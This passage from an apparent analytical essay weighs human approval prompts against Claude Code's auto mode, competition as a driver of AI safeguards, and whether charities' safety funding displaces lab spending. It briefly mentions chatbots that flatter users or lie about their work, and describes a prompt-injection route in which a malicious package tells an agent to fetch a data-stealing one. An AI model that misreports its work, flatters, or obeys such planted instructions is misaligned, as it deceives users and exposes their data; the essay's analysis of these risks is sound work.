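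The approval prompts also protected people less than they might seem to. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approved 97% of them. Most requests were probably harmless, but people may also have stopped reading the prompts. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers in which one prompt asked them to approve a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused. Auto mode, in which software judges each action and blocks those that look dangerous, would have stopped 89%.

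By these figures, human reviewers would let through about 86 of every 100 such commands and the software about 11. The testers may have been less careful than people working with their own files because they had less to lose. Anthropic also had an interest in the result. The company reports that business customers who used auto mode completed about 25% more code changes, but the busiest teams may have been the first to adopt it.

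In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for most individual and team plans. This change replaced a safeguard that interrupted users with one that usually doesn't. Machine designers similarly try to build guards that workers have no reason to bypass. Competition for customers can encourage safeguards like this, because users want both speed and protection and will choose a product that offers both.

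Willison agrees that auto mode is better than constant prompts but doubts it stops every attack that hides instructions in material the agent reads. For example, a malicious software package could tell the agent to download a second package that steals data. In a test Anthropic commissioned from another company, none of 720 attacks on Anthropic's newer models succeeded, but these were repeated attempts at 72 scenarios. Even if the scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, no successes in 72 would be compatible with a success rate of up to about 4%, and real attackers can look for scenarios that work.

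### The "race to the top"

Anthropic hopes that competition can improve safeguards more generally. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) calls this a "race to the top". If one leading company shows that it can be careful and still succeed, its rivals will have to match it. Amodei argues that this works only if the careful company is at the frontier.

Competition pushes AI labs to fix faults that customers notice. If a chatbot flatters its users or lies about its work, they complain, and its maker hurries to fix the problem before they leave. Once one company has a solution, the others are under pressure to find one. Permission prompts and GPT-6.1 Astra both fit this pattern. The biological filters don't, because Anthropic's rivals try to win customers by pointing out that their own models are less restrictive.

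Even where the pressure works, it doesn't guarantee that every developer will adopt good enough safeguards. Meta published its first safety framework 17 months after Anthropic did. For a danger that any one company could cause, the least careful developer matters most. Suppose, with invented figures, that four labs each have a 2% chance of causing a disaster in a year and a fifth has a 5% chance. The chance of at least one disaster is about 12%. If the four careful labs cut their own risk to 0.5%, the total falls to about 7%, and most of the remaining risk comes from the fifth lab. A minimum standard for everyone would have to address that lab's risk directly.

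Anthropic can cite some evidence that other labs imitated it. OpenAI's phased release of Astra resembled Anthropic's release of Mythos, and most leading labs eventually wrote safety frameworks. But OpenAI had its own evidence that Astra was dangerous, and both companies were under political scrutiny, so OpenAI might have restricted the model without Anthropic's example. A company that must stay at the frontier to set an example also adds a competitor to the race, which makes a catastrophe more likely in Gan's high-risk case.

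Amodei doesn't claim that good examples are enough. In the same essay, he accepts that a commercial race to the bottom can make the risks worse, and he calls for all leading developers to slow down. He adds that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China, or Chinese projects would overtake them. In November, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risk depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold back a model that seems dangerous. His position is therefore closer to his critics' than the slogan suggests. They disagree less about whether good examples are enough than about how far to trust the willing companies until binding rules exist.

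### Paying for work that labs would do anyway

If labs already have a commercial reason to build some safeguards, charities that fund the same work may achieve little. A profit-seeking lab keeps spending on a safeguard until another dollar would bring it less than a dollar's benefit. Suppose a lab would spend $100 million on research into monitoring its agents. If a charity funds and publishes $10 million of the same research, the lab needs to spend only $90 million. Total spending doesn't change, and the charity has in effect given the lab $10 million.

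The result is different for work that mostly protects others. If the lab would have spent only $5 million on such work, the charity's $10 million can replace at most $5 million of the lab's spending, so it adds at least $5 million. On this argument, donors should prefer work such as campaigning for laws, treaty verification, or ambitious safety approaches that no company expects to profit from. The Hugging Face incident strengthened this argument by giving labs a much stronger reason to pay for isolation and monitoring themselves.

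The incident also shows a weakness in the argument, which depends on labs knowing their own interests. Before July, OpenAI hadn't extended its monitors to the hacking tests, even though doing so would probably have saved it far more than it cost. Outside research that revealed the danger a few months earlier could have made a large difference. Published research can also reach smaller labs that would have spent nothing on it, and outside investigations are valuable partly because they are independent of the lab. Nobody appears to have measured how much labs cut their own spending when others pay for similar work.

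Visible accidents make companies, voters and governments more cautious, so preventing a small one may delay rules that would have prevented a large one. If so, some work that makes today's models safer might do little good in the long run. But small accidents still hurt people, and nobody can ensure that the next accident will be small enough to learn from. Campaigning for laws might also achieve less than donors hope, because AI companies can respond by spending more on lobbying.
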